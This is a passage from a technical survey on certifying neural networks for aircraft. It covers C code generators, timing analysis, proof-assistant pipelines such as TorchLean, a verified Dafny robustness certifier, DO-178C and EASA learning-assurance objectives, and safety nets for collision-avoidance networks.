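A convolution can use six nested loops, which follow the mathematical formula closely, or a matrix multiplication, which is faster but uses more memory. The choice can change the order of the additions, and therefore the last digits of the result. ONERA's public *ACETONE* repository contains a program that compares the C code's output with Keras's. The repository's scripts run this comparison on 1,000 inputs each for a collision-avoidance network and LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

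With fixed loops and memory, engineers can also bound the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take on a given processor for any input. They need this bound because a collision warning that arrives too late is as bad as a wrong one. Measuring the program many times gives only the longest time observed, and a run with a rare memory delay can take longer. A static timing tool such as OTAWA analyses the compiled program together with a model of the processor. It works out how many times each loop can run and how many cycles each instruction can take, then finds the slowest path.

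For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the inner loop body runs 4,096 times. If each pass takes at most 20 cycles, all the passes together take at most 81,920 cycles, and the tool adds the time for the surrounding code. This calculation is much harder when a framework chooses kernels and allocates memory while it runs. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) therefore also translate Keras networks into C before analysing their timing.

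### The cost in speed

The main objection to this approach is that plain C code lacks much of what makes modern networks fast. Mainstream tools use kernels tuned to a particular processor and can pass work to graphics processors and other accelerators.

The objection does not hold for some networks. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* describes another generator that turns Keras networks into C. On its benchmarks, the longest measured execution time was on average 62% lower than with TensorFlow Lite, probably because an interpreter adds work to every operation, which matters more when the operations are small. These are measured times, not proven bounds, so they do not establish how much faster the C code is in the worst case. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues also compared ACETONE with the C code generators Keras2c and uTVM, not only with slow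 research prototypes.

Large image networks are different. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up ACETONE's code by spreading it over several processor cores. They say the aircraft industry is moving from single-core to multi-core processors but is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

The extension decides before compilation which core runs which layer and when. Each layer keeps its original C code, so it can still be traced to the model. When one core needs a result from another, the core that produced the result copies it to a shared array and changes a flag, and the core that needs it waits for the flag before reading. Four cores need 24 extra variables for this. Twenty cores would need 760, but safety-critical systems rarely use more than four at a time because of the cost of certification.

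Finding the best schedule is an NP-complete problem. On random graphs with 50 tasks, an exact solver took at least 54 minutes on average and often hit its one-hour limit. A simpler method, which avoids waiting for data by copying some tasks to several cores, was up to ten times faster and often found schedules about as good.

They tested the result on an image network based on GoogLeNet, whose middle section splits into four parallel branches:

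| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed bound, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |
| Computed bound, parallel section | 4.81 billion cycles | 2.60 billion cycles | 46% |
| Measured, parallel section | 272 million cycles | 186 million cycles | 31% |

The measured reduction for the whole network was also 8%. Using four cores reduces the total so little because two convolutions before the parallel section account for 83% of the total bound, and the schedule does not divide them. A user can split such layers by hand, but that changes the graph and makes it harder to compare with the original. The measured gain in the parallel section was smaller than the computed one. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the difference to cores waiting for each other before they could overwrite shared data.

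The measured savings suggest that the whole network took roughly a billion cycles on the test processor. At a billion cycles per second, that is about a second per image, which is too slow for a camera that has to guide a landing. The bound of 26.8 billion cycles, or almost 27 seconds, overstates the time because OTAWA had no model of the test processor and the team computed the bounds for a different ARM chip.

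The bounds are also less complete than those for a single core. Cores that share memory can delay each other, and the study adds a safety margin for these delays instead of analysing them. One layer took much longer than usual in one of ten measured runs, so fewer runs might have missed the slowdown.

### The cost in supported operators

A restricted format also limits which networks a team can use. ACETONE's multi-core version handles convolutional networks and ordinary layered ones. None of the generators that Valot and colleagues considered supported LSTM layers, so they rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that. The exported ONNX files always needed changes before a generator would accept them, and each change gives a reviewer another step to check.

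Defenders of the approach can reply that a safety profile is meant to have a short list of operators, because each one needs a specification, a template, a timing analysis and perhaps a proof. A sensor network with a few ordinary layers needs only a handful of operators, and designers already accept similar limits when they want to use a verifier. This reply is convincing for the loads network, where the generated C code stayed far within the tolerance. It is weaker for the vision networks that manufacturers would like to use for landing, which need more operators and much more computing power.

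A precise format may also prevent fewer faults than its supporters hope. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023), a study of the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX, linked faulty conversions to unusual models but not to changes in the ONNX specification. A restricted profile should help because it would exclude many unusual models. But a converter can still mishandle a perfectly defined operator, and tracing the C code back to the ONNX file will not reveal whether that file matches the trained model.

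## The case for building the pipeline in a proof assistant

Some researchers would avoid the risk of a faulty conversion by not using the ONNX file. They define the network once, in the language of a proof assistant, and use this definition to train the network, run it and prove theorems about it. *TorchLean*, first released in February 2026, is the most ambitious attempt. It points out that a robustness certificate for a network with the wrong padding certifies a computation that nobody intended.

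### What the kernel checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq (now Rocq), the user writes definitions, states a theorem and builds a proof, helped by automatic search procedures. For the running example, the theorem would be that m > 0 for all real x₁ and x₂ in the square. The proof could follow the steps that led to the linear bound m = 2x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0.1.

A small program, the kernel, checks each of these steps against fixed rules of logic. The search procedures can be large and contain bugs, but those bugs cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any proof that breaks the rules. With an ordinary verifier, the user has to trust all the code that computes bounds and keeps track of branches, which is much more code than the kernel.

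However, the definitions stay in the trusted base. If someone defines a convolution with the padding at the wrong end, the kernel will accept theorems about the wrong network. A person still has to read the definitions and the theorem to check that they express what the engineers meant.

### A proved bound on the error rate

The error rate TensorFlow measures on a test set only estimates the true error rate, the probability of a mistake on a new input from the same source. MLCert, a system Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart presented in 2019, uses Coq to prove bounds on the true error rate.

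For one fixed network and m independent test examples, the standard bound is

Pr[true error > measured error + ε] ≤ exp(−2mε²).

Suppose a classifier misreads 2% of 10,000 test images. With ε = 0.0186, the right-hand side is about 0.001, so the true error rate is below 3.9% with 99.9% confidence.

The same formula does not work for the training images, because training chose the weights to fit them. But if each weight has a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many possible networks, and one can add up the probabilities for all of them:

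Pr[true error > training error + ε] ≤ N · exp(−2mε²),

where N is the number of possible networks. With 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, N is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. For 60,000 training images and the same confidence as before, ε is about 0.22, so a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on 22% of new inputs. With 100,000 such weights, ε is greater than 1 and the bound is useless. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) takes another route. Rademacher complexity measures how well the possible networks can fit random labels, and it can give tighter bounds than counting them.

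The bound with N covers every possible setting of the weights, so it holds however the weights were chosen. TensorFlow can therefore train the network outside Coq, and MLCert needs only the resulting weights. The user still has to trust that the weights were transferred correctly, that the mistakes were counted correctly, and that the examples are independent and resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Like test accuracy, the bound does not prove that the classifier satisfies a specified property.

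### TensorFlow networks in Isabelle

Proving a property of a trained network in a proof assistant requires a representation of that network in the assistant. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) presented a prototype that imports networks from TensorFlow, and demonstrated it on a digit classifier. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) documents the current version, which reads the format of TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript edition of TensorFlow. This format stores the layers in a JSON file and the weights and biases in a binary file. The import command turns the network into Isabelle definitions and proves that it meets the requirements of the formal model.

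The two example networks in the documentation are tiny. One has nine inputs, three hidden units and four outputs, and sorts 3 × 3 pixel images into four compass directions. The other has four inputs, 16 hidden units and three outputs, and detects whether a 2 × 2 pixel image contains a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line.

The line classifier has 131 weights and biases, but Brucker and Stell proved that it is equivalent to a formula short enough to read. If the pixels x₃, x₂, x₁ and x₀ run from 0 (white) to 1 (black), the formula amounts to computing

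s = x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀.

The network reports a line in one direction if s is between 2.5 and 3.5 or between 11.5 and 12.5. It reports a line in the other direction if s is between 4.5 and 5.5 or between 9.5 and 10.5. For any other value of s, it reports no line.

This formula shows how robust the network is. A picture in which only x₃ and x₂ are black has s = 3. If each pixel can be off by up to 0.04, s stays between 2.88 and 3.48, so the answer cannot change. Brucker and Stell proved this in Isabelle. At 0.05, s could reach 3.6 and the network could miss the line.

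The formula also reveals a fault. If x₀ is 0.375 and the other pixels are white, s is 3, so the network classifies a grey dot as a line, even though it classifies black lines with 100% accuracy. A network of useful size has no such readable formula, and proofs about it would need the bounds and case splits that verifiers use.

Isabelle computes with exact real numbers and TensorFlow with 32-bit floating point, so Brucker and Stell use tests to link the two, comparing their outputs on the same inputs. For the compass network, they accept differences of up to 0.001. Some of their proofs evaluate the network by running code that Isabelle generates. This is faster than having the kernel check every step, but it adds the code generator to the trusted base.

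### One graph for training, running and proving

TorchLean also brings training into the proof assistant. Its developers work at the California Institute of Technology, Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Illinois, where the α,β-CROWN team is based. A TorchLean program looks much like a PyTorch program, with layers, a loss and a training loop, and Lean can translate it into a graph. Each node has a number, an operation, an output shape and a list of the nodes it reads, which must have lower numbers. A proof about the whole graph can therefore go through the nodes in order, using at each node the facts already proved about earlier ones.

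The same graph can process several kinds of numbers. In the running example, it can produce the margin at the centre of the square, the interval bounds and the linear bounds. In a conventional toolchain, the framework computes the margin and a separate verifier computes the bounds, and the two programs may implement the same layer differently. In TorchLean, all three computations refer to one definition of each operation.

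Lean also checks the shapes of tensors before the program runs. Suppose a classifier adds a bias for each class to a table of scores with one row per image and one column per class. If the batch contains as many images as there are classes, a program that adds the bias along the wrong axis still runs and produces plausible numbers. TorchLean requires the programmer to specify how the bias spreads across the table, which makes this mistake easier to catch.

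The translation from program to graph could itself go wrong. For a restricted set of programs that only compute outputs, the developers proved that the graph gives the same result as the program, including the same error if the shapes do not match. They have not yet proved this for every program a user might write.

#### Gradients

A conventional framework computes gradients with a hand-written rule for each operation, which its developers test on examples. TorchLean's developers proved that backpropagation is correct for any graph G whose individual operations have correct rules:

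backprop(G, x, v) = (DG(x))ᵀ v.

Here DG(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and v sets how much each output counts. The theorem also covers the case where several later nodes use the same value and backpropagation has to add their contributions. A ReLU has no derivative at exactly 0, so the theorem needs extra conditions there. The theorem also holds only for real numbers, whereas an actual training run rounds its results.

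Correct gradients are not essential for most of the properties in the earlier sections. A wrong gradient produces worse weights, but a verifier would check those weights anyway. A theorem that the gradients are correct matters more when the property contains a derivative. For example, to prove that a neural controller is stable, engineers often look for an energy-like function V and show that it decreases as the system moves, which requires the gradient of V.

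#### Rounding and fast kernels

Lean has built-in floating-point numbers, but external code computes the results, so Lean's kernel cannot be used to reason about them. TorchLean therefore adds two definitions of floating-point arithmetic. One describes 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, including infinity and NaN, and Lean can run it. The other takes the exact result of each operation and rounds it, which makes it easier to prove how errors build up through a network. TorchLean proves that the two agree for basic operations such as addition and multiplication, as long as no result is infinite or NaN.

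They have not proved that any processor follows these definitions. A theorem about a real device therefore has to assume explicitly that the device's processor does.

Fast kernels are also unverified. TorchLean can use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming graphics processors, for operations such as matrix multiplication and convolution. Lean has access to the types of these functions' inputs and outputs but not to the code inside them. TorchLean attaches a contract to each function that specifies when its result should match the formal definition, including details such as memory layout and the order of additions. The developers can test whether a kernel meets its contract, but they have not proved that it does. A team that uses these kernels for speed can at least see where it is relying on unverified code.

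#### Checking another tool's proof

TorchLean can compute interval and linear bounds itself, but external verifiers often find better ones. It therefore accepts proof certificates, which record the bounds for each node in the graph. A checker written in Lean recomputes each node's bounds from those of the earlier nodes and compares them with the certificate.

In the running example, the checker computes that x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 0.4]. A certificate with the interval [−0.1, 0.5] passes because that interval contains the computed one, while a certificate with [0, 0.3] fails because it does not. For intervals, the developers proved that if every node passes this check, the true values lie within the certified bounds. The external verifier can then be arbitrarily complicated, because a mistake in it leads to a rejected certificate rather than a false guarantee.

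### TorchLean's experiments

TorchLean is not meant to outperform specialised tools, and its experiments are mostly small demonstrations. One certifies a digit classifier with 64 inputs and a single linear layer. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per input, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image. This is among the easiest verification problems because, without ReLUs, a single pass gives the exact worst-case margin.

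A harder experiment used 30 problems in the VNN-COMP format, with fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Method | Where it ran | Problems proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| α-CROWN | External, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |
| α-CROWN | External, graphics processor | 13 of 30 | 7.7 s |

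The Lean versions proved fewer than half as many problems as the external tool. The external tool's results count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker confirms their bounds.

Even for the six problems that the Lean versions proved, the results are weaker than theorems. To process the networks quickly, the program used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about. The user therefore has to trust the compiled program and its rounding as well as the kernel. *TorchLean* calls theorems "proved" and the results of such programs "checked".

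The slowdown from exact semantics was clearest in an experiment with a neural controller. One stage searches for states in which the controller violates its stability condition and retrains the network on them. With ten candidate states and one search step, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, with TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic.

### A verified robustness certifier

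A much smaller verified program can already provide useful guarantees. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) leaves training to ordinary software and verifies only the program that decides whether an answer is robust. That program is written in Dafny, whose verifier turns claims about a program into formulas for an automatic solver. Dafny has no small proof-checking kernel, so the trusted base includes its verifier, the solver and the compiler.

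#### The margin check

The certifier needs a number L, called a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the input moves by at most ε in straight-line distance, the margin changes by at most εL. The predicted class therefore cannot change if

m > εL

for every rival class.

To find L, the program bounds each weight matrix's operator norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, and multiplies the bounds across layers. It can ignore the ReLUs because a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. For the last layer, the program uses the difference between the weights of the two classes.

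In the running example, the first layer stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The weights of the two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference (1, −1) has length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. At the centre of the square, the margin is 0.3, so no movement shorter than 0.15 can change the answer. The corners of the square are 0.141 from the centre, so this one comparison proves the property for the whole square.

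The program computes L once for each network and pair of classes. It then certifies an output in about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

#### Three flaws in an earlier certifier

The idea comes from Klas Leino and co-workers, who published a certifier of this kind in 2021. Tobler and colleagues found that it could certify answers that were not robust.

Its method of computing operator norms was already a problem. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the vector grows. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early can make L too small. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root. For the first layer of the running example, the estimate starts at 2, falls to 1.68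 and then 1.54, and approaches √2 ≈ 1.41 from above. Stopping early gives a larger L, which is less precise but safe.

The code also contained two bugs. One was that it added a tiny constant at each step to avoid dividing by zero, which made L far too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were both classified correctly and robust at a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it had certified, Tobler and colleagues found a change within that distance that altered the network's classification.

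The second bug was that the code, which should have left only the winning class out of the comparison, also left out every class that tied with it. If all the scores were equal, the code compared nothing and certified the answer as robust to input changes of any size, even though the slightest change can break a tie.

The third flaw came from rounding. For a network with extremely small weights, the program computed L as 0 and certified everything. The Dafny version avoids this by calculating with exact fractions.

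#### How many inputs it certified

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with Leino's method, which keeps L small, and applied the verified certifier to the test images. Fashion MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Images | Hidden units | Distance ε | Accuracy | Certified | Correct and certified | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
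| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The certified shares are at most 0.3 percentage points below those of the unverified certifier on the same networks, so the proof sacrifices almost no precision. On MNIST, attacks showed that any sound certifier could have certified at most another 1.72% of the images.

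The distances are small, however. A straight-line distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels by about 0.01 each. The certified-training results for MNIST covered changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel at once, so the percentages are not comparable.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low because the certifier handles only fully connected layers with ReLUs and no biases. Tobler and colleagues expect support for biases to be easy to add. More advanced networks are correct and certified on 78.1% of inputs at the same distance, but their certifiers are unverified.

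The proof also assumes some standard facts of linear algebra without proving them and models the network in real arithmetic. The certifier's calculations are exact, but the scores it receives come from a program that rounds.

### Rewriting the framework or verifying a checker

The main objection to building the whole pipeline in a proof assistant is the work required. TensorFlow has hundreds of operations, and its kernels have been tuned for years. For each new operation, TorchLean needs a formal definition, a derivative rule, rules for bounds, a finite-precision model and a way to check certificates. Tobler and colleagues cite past experience suggesting that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. If the resulting pipeline also runs thousands of times slower, few teams will use it to train a large image classifier.

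Tobler and colleagues respond that only the checker needs to be proved correct. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying, so it doesn't matter whether the program that found them has bugs. Similarly, a team can train in TensorFlow and search for proofs with any tool it likes, as long as a verified program checks the result. TorchLean itself takes this approach when it accepts external certificates.

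This reply is convincing for properties of a finished network. A bug in the optimiser or the gradient code can make the network worse, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a false property. The three flaws in Leino's certifier also suggest that effort is best spent on the checker, because each produced false guarantees.

However, a checker can be simple only if the evidence is simple. A Lipschitz bound is a single number for each pair of classes, but it is usually too large to certify much for networks trained in the ordinary way. Branch-and-bound can prove more, but its certificate must account for every branch and can become very large. Marabou can already produce such certificates.

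A verified checker still needs a precise definition of the network. It has to read the weights and use the correct definition of each layer, so an import error can make it check the wrong function. TorchLean's shared graph is most useful as a fixed reference for importers, checkers and kernels, much like the verified ONNX operators. A team could adopt the definitions and the checker without moving its training into Lean.

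## The case for process evidence and run-time protection

A verified checker can show that a network satisfies a property, but the network is only one part of a product. A camera lens can fog up, the training images may contain no snow, and a pilot may misread a display. Aviation regulators and many safety engineers conclude that no single proof can cover all these problems, so they want evidence about every stage of a product's life, from data collection to monitoring in service. They also want the system to stay safe when the network makes a mistake.

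### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It lists objectives for the development process and does not require mathematical proofs. The number of objectives depends on the harm that a software failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level C covers major failures, Level D covers minor ones, and Level E covers failures that have no effect on safety.

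At Levels A to C, developers must build an unbroken chain from requirements to code. System requirements lead to high-level software requirements, which lead to low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. If the software has to warn the pilot when another aircraft comes within 500 feet, the low-level requirements would define how to calculate the distance and what to compare it with, and a few lines of code would implement them. A reviewer can follow the chain in either direction and find any code that traces back to no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

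Developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For "if the aircraft is near and closing", this takes one test with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unwanted function.

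*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why a learned network cannot be fully traced to its requirements. The code of a layer is easy to trace because it only multiplies and adds. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

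Full code coverage also reveals almost nothing about what a network has learned. In the running example, a single test at the centre of the square executes every statement. It would still do so if training had set the weight on x₂ in h₂ to 1 instead of −1, even though the margin would then be −0.5 everywhere in the square.

### A Level D network on paper

Dmitriev and colleagues asked whether a team could nevertheless satisfy DO-178C at Level D. They considered a generic deep convolutional network that does not learn in service, not a particular classifier, and worked through the standard's objectives on paper. The main ones are:

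| Level D objective | How a team could meet it |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and follow from the system requirements | Write them as ordinary text and review them |
| The software has a defined architecture | Treat the network as one component |
| The program meets the high-level requirements, even with abnormal inputs | Test it against each requirement |
| The tests cover all high-level requirements | Review the tests |
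| The program works on the target computer | Run tests on that computer |

Dmitriev and colleagues solve this by placing training at system level, before the software process begins. The software team receives the trained model as a finished design, which serves as the low-level requirements for the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights.

The study doesn't name a training framework. Under its arrangement, DO-178C's software objectives would apply to the code the team writes from the model, but not to TensorFlow.

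The weights caused another difficulty. DO-178C has a category for data files, such as configuration tables, that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. A developer has to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they exclude the category. Their exclusion suits a program with the weights compiled into it, like the output of the C code generators, better than one whose interpreter loads a separate .tflite file.

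The study concludes that a team can meet every applicable objective at Level D. This is useful for simple pilot aids, but it holds largely because Level D omits the difficult objectives. Both problems return at Level C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since demonstrated compatibility with conventional processes up to Level C for a few applications, including a runway sign classifier, but that standard methods are not enough at higher levels.

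### EASA's W-shaped process

In a joint project in 2019 and 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, designed a development process for learned systems. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean added a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the W.

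EASA calls the evidence from this process "learning assurance". The objectives below come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024. The paper is guidance for future approvals, not law, and it does not cover networks that continue to learn in service.

#### Data

The team first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. For a camera, this could include ranges for brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The team then collects data that represent the whole domain and divides them into three sets. It trains networks on the first, uses the second to choose between them, and keeps the third for the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

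The tests have to cover all pairs of the domain's parameters. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are almost 10 million possible combinations of conditions but only 1,125 pairs of ranges. One test image covers 45 of these pairs, so covering them all is manageable.

#### Checking the network twice

EASA separates the trained model from the inference model, its term for the converted network that runs on the target computer. The team has to check both:

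| | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Measure it on the test set | Measure it again on the same set and explain any difference |
| Requirements | Test the network against them | Test again on the target computer, connected to the real sensors or a representative interface |
| Small disturbances, such as sensor noise | Show stable outputs across the domain | Show this again |
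| Adverse conditions | Test fog, snow, inputs from outside the domain and deliberate attacks | Test edge cases and inputs from outside the domain |
| Specific to this stage | Show that training is repeatable and that the predicted error limits hold | Show that conversion preserved the required properties, and assess differences in hardware and libraries |

The first set of checks shows whether training worked, and the second shows whether conversion preserved the result. A team that tested only the final program could not easily tell a bad network from a bad conversion.

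Comparing accuracy alone can miss changes that conversion makes to individual answers. For example, if the trained model misclassifies 180 of 10,000 test images and the inference model misclassifies 185, conversion may have corrected 20 answers and introduced 25 new errors. EASA therefore also expects the team to set tolerances in advance for the difference between the two models' outputs.

EASA's description of conversion matches the export from TensorFlow. The team has to identify every step and confirm that it does not affect the network's behaviour. Quantisation often does, and then the team has to assess it as part of the learning process, so the checks on the trained model also have to cover the quantised network. Changes that stay within the tolerances can wait until implementation.

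The training software gets more attention here than in the Level D study. A team has to document how much its safety case relies on the training environment and qualify that environment accordingly. It also has to examine differences between the mathematical libraries used for training and those on the target, unless it verifies all the network's properties on the target. Graphics processors will need separate guidance because the existing rules do not cover features such as non-deterministic pipelining.

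#### An objective that current theory cannot meet

One of the objectives asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate in development and the error rate in service. The concept paper gives a classical bound:

gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d measures the complexity of the functions the network can represent. With d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.55. A network with no errors in training could then misclassify more than half of its inputs in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples.

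EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. It suggests computing a bound from a large, separate test set instead, like MLCert's bound for a fixed network. That bound holds only if the test data resemble what the aircraft will encounter, which is why so many of EASA's objectives concern data.

#### The place of proofs

The concept paper describes formal methods as promising for showing robustness, although current research seems limited to local evaluations. It also states that specific methods, such as formal ones, will probably be needed to show that conversion preserved the network's properties. In this process, a proof is one piece of evidence alongside tests, reviews and records.

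### Monitors and fallbacks

Even complete evidence describes the network only under the conditions for which the team prepared it. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check in service that the inputs still fit the expected distribution, because the performance figures from development no longer apply to inputs outside it. EASA's objectives also include monitoring the operating conditions, detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data for later investigation.

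A common design adds a monitor and a simple fallback to the network. The monitor is a conventional program that checks whether the input is in the permitted range and whether the output is plausible. If a check fails, the system ignores the network and uses the fallback, which might be an older algorithm, a cautious manoeuvre, or a warning followed by handing control to the pilot. Engineers can develop the monitor and fallback to a higher level of assurance than the network.

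Monitors work well with proofs. In the running example, the margin is provably positive throughout the square. A monitor needs only four comparisons to check whether an input lies inside the square, and the fallback can handle any input outside it. But a camera image has no such simple limits, so the monitor has to estimate whether the image is unusual, and it can be wrong.

Suppose a network classifies a million images and gets 1,000 wrong. A monitor that catches 99% of the errors leaves ten. If it also rejects 1% of the correct answers, it raises almost 10,000 false alarms, about ten for every error it catches. A fallback that interrupts the pilot that often might be dangerous. The 99% also has to be measured on errors like those that occur in service, and a monitor trained on the same data as the network may fail on the same unusual images.

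### Safety nets of stored answers

For some functions, engineers know the correct answer for every input on a grid and can store those answers wherever the network is wrong. The ACAS Xu networks are an example, because researchers built them to compress a large table of advice. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original calculation for the ACAS X family of systems fills hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

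#### How the design works

A safety net combines a network with a small table of corrections. The developers run the network on every grid point and compare its advice with the original table. Wherever the two differ, they store the input and the correct advice. In service, a check module looks for the current input among the stored corrections and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The system therefore always gives the original table's advice at the grid points.

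Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They tried several network sizes and activation functions and trained each combination five times. The best networks used ReLU, and making the layers wider than 50 to 100 units brought little benefit. The final systems were:

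| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network gives the correct advice | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

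These totals do not match the paper's statement elsewhere that the vertical networks typically need a far smaller share of corrections than the horizontal ones. Speed is not a problem, because an answer took less than 0.05 milliseconds on average on a workstation's ordinary processor, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

Christensen and colleagues used the same data for training and testing. Although this would normally be a serious mistake, it is reasonable here because the grid contains every input the system will ever look up, so the network only has to memorise the table. They argue that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, and that checking every grid point also meets EASA's objectives for testing against requirements. A poor network increases the number of corrections but does not make the system less correct.

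#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to grid points. Real aircraft are nearly always between them, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. In the horizontal system, neighbouring points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. The original systems interpolate between points, so their advice may differ from the safety net's.

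An earlier design by Mathieu Damour and co-workers covered the space between the points. They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box. If the verifiers could not confirm this, the researchers stored the table's entries for that box. However, they did this only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

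The systems in the new study are also much simpler than the real ones. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers speeds up to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of a certified system's size.

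The reported savings in memory are misleading for the same reason. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the fuller ACAS system's table of at least 4 GiB. But their safety nets return only one piece of advice per grid point, which a plain array could store in one byte. The array would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets, and would give the same advice without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, but an array with two pieces of advice per byte would need only 17 MiB. The study therefore shows that the correction method works, but not that these small systems benefit from a network.

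The check of all grid points also has to cover the deployed program. If the aircraft's computer rounds differently from the workstation, the order of two nearly equal scores could reverse at a point for which the developers stored no correction. Repeating the check on the aircraft's computer would solve this. At the workstation's speed, checking all 36.5 million vertical points would take about half an hour.

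No such table exists for a camera, because nobody can list the correct answer for every possible image. Image classifiers therefore have to rely on monitors instead of safety nets, which suit networks that compress a known function.

### Rules and products in 2026

EASA has not finished turning its guidance into rules. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

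On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

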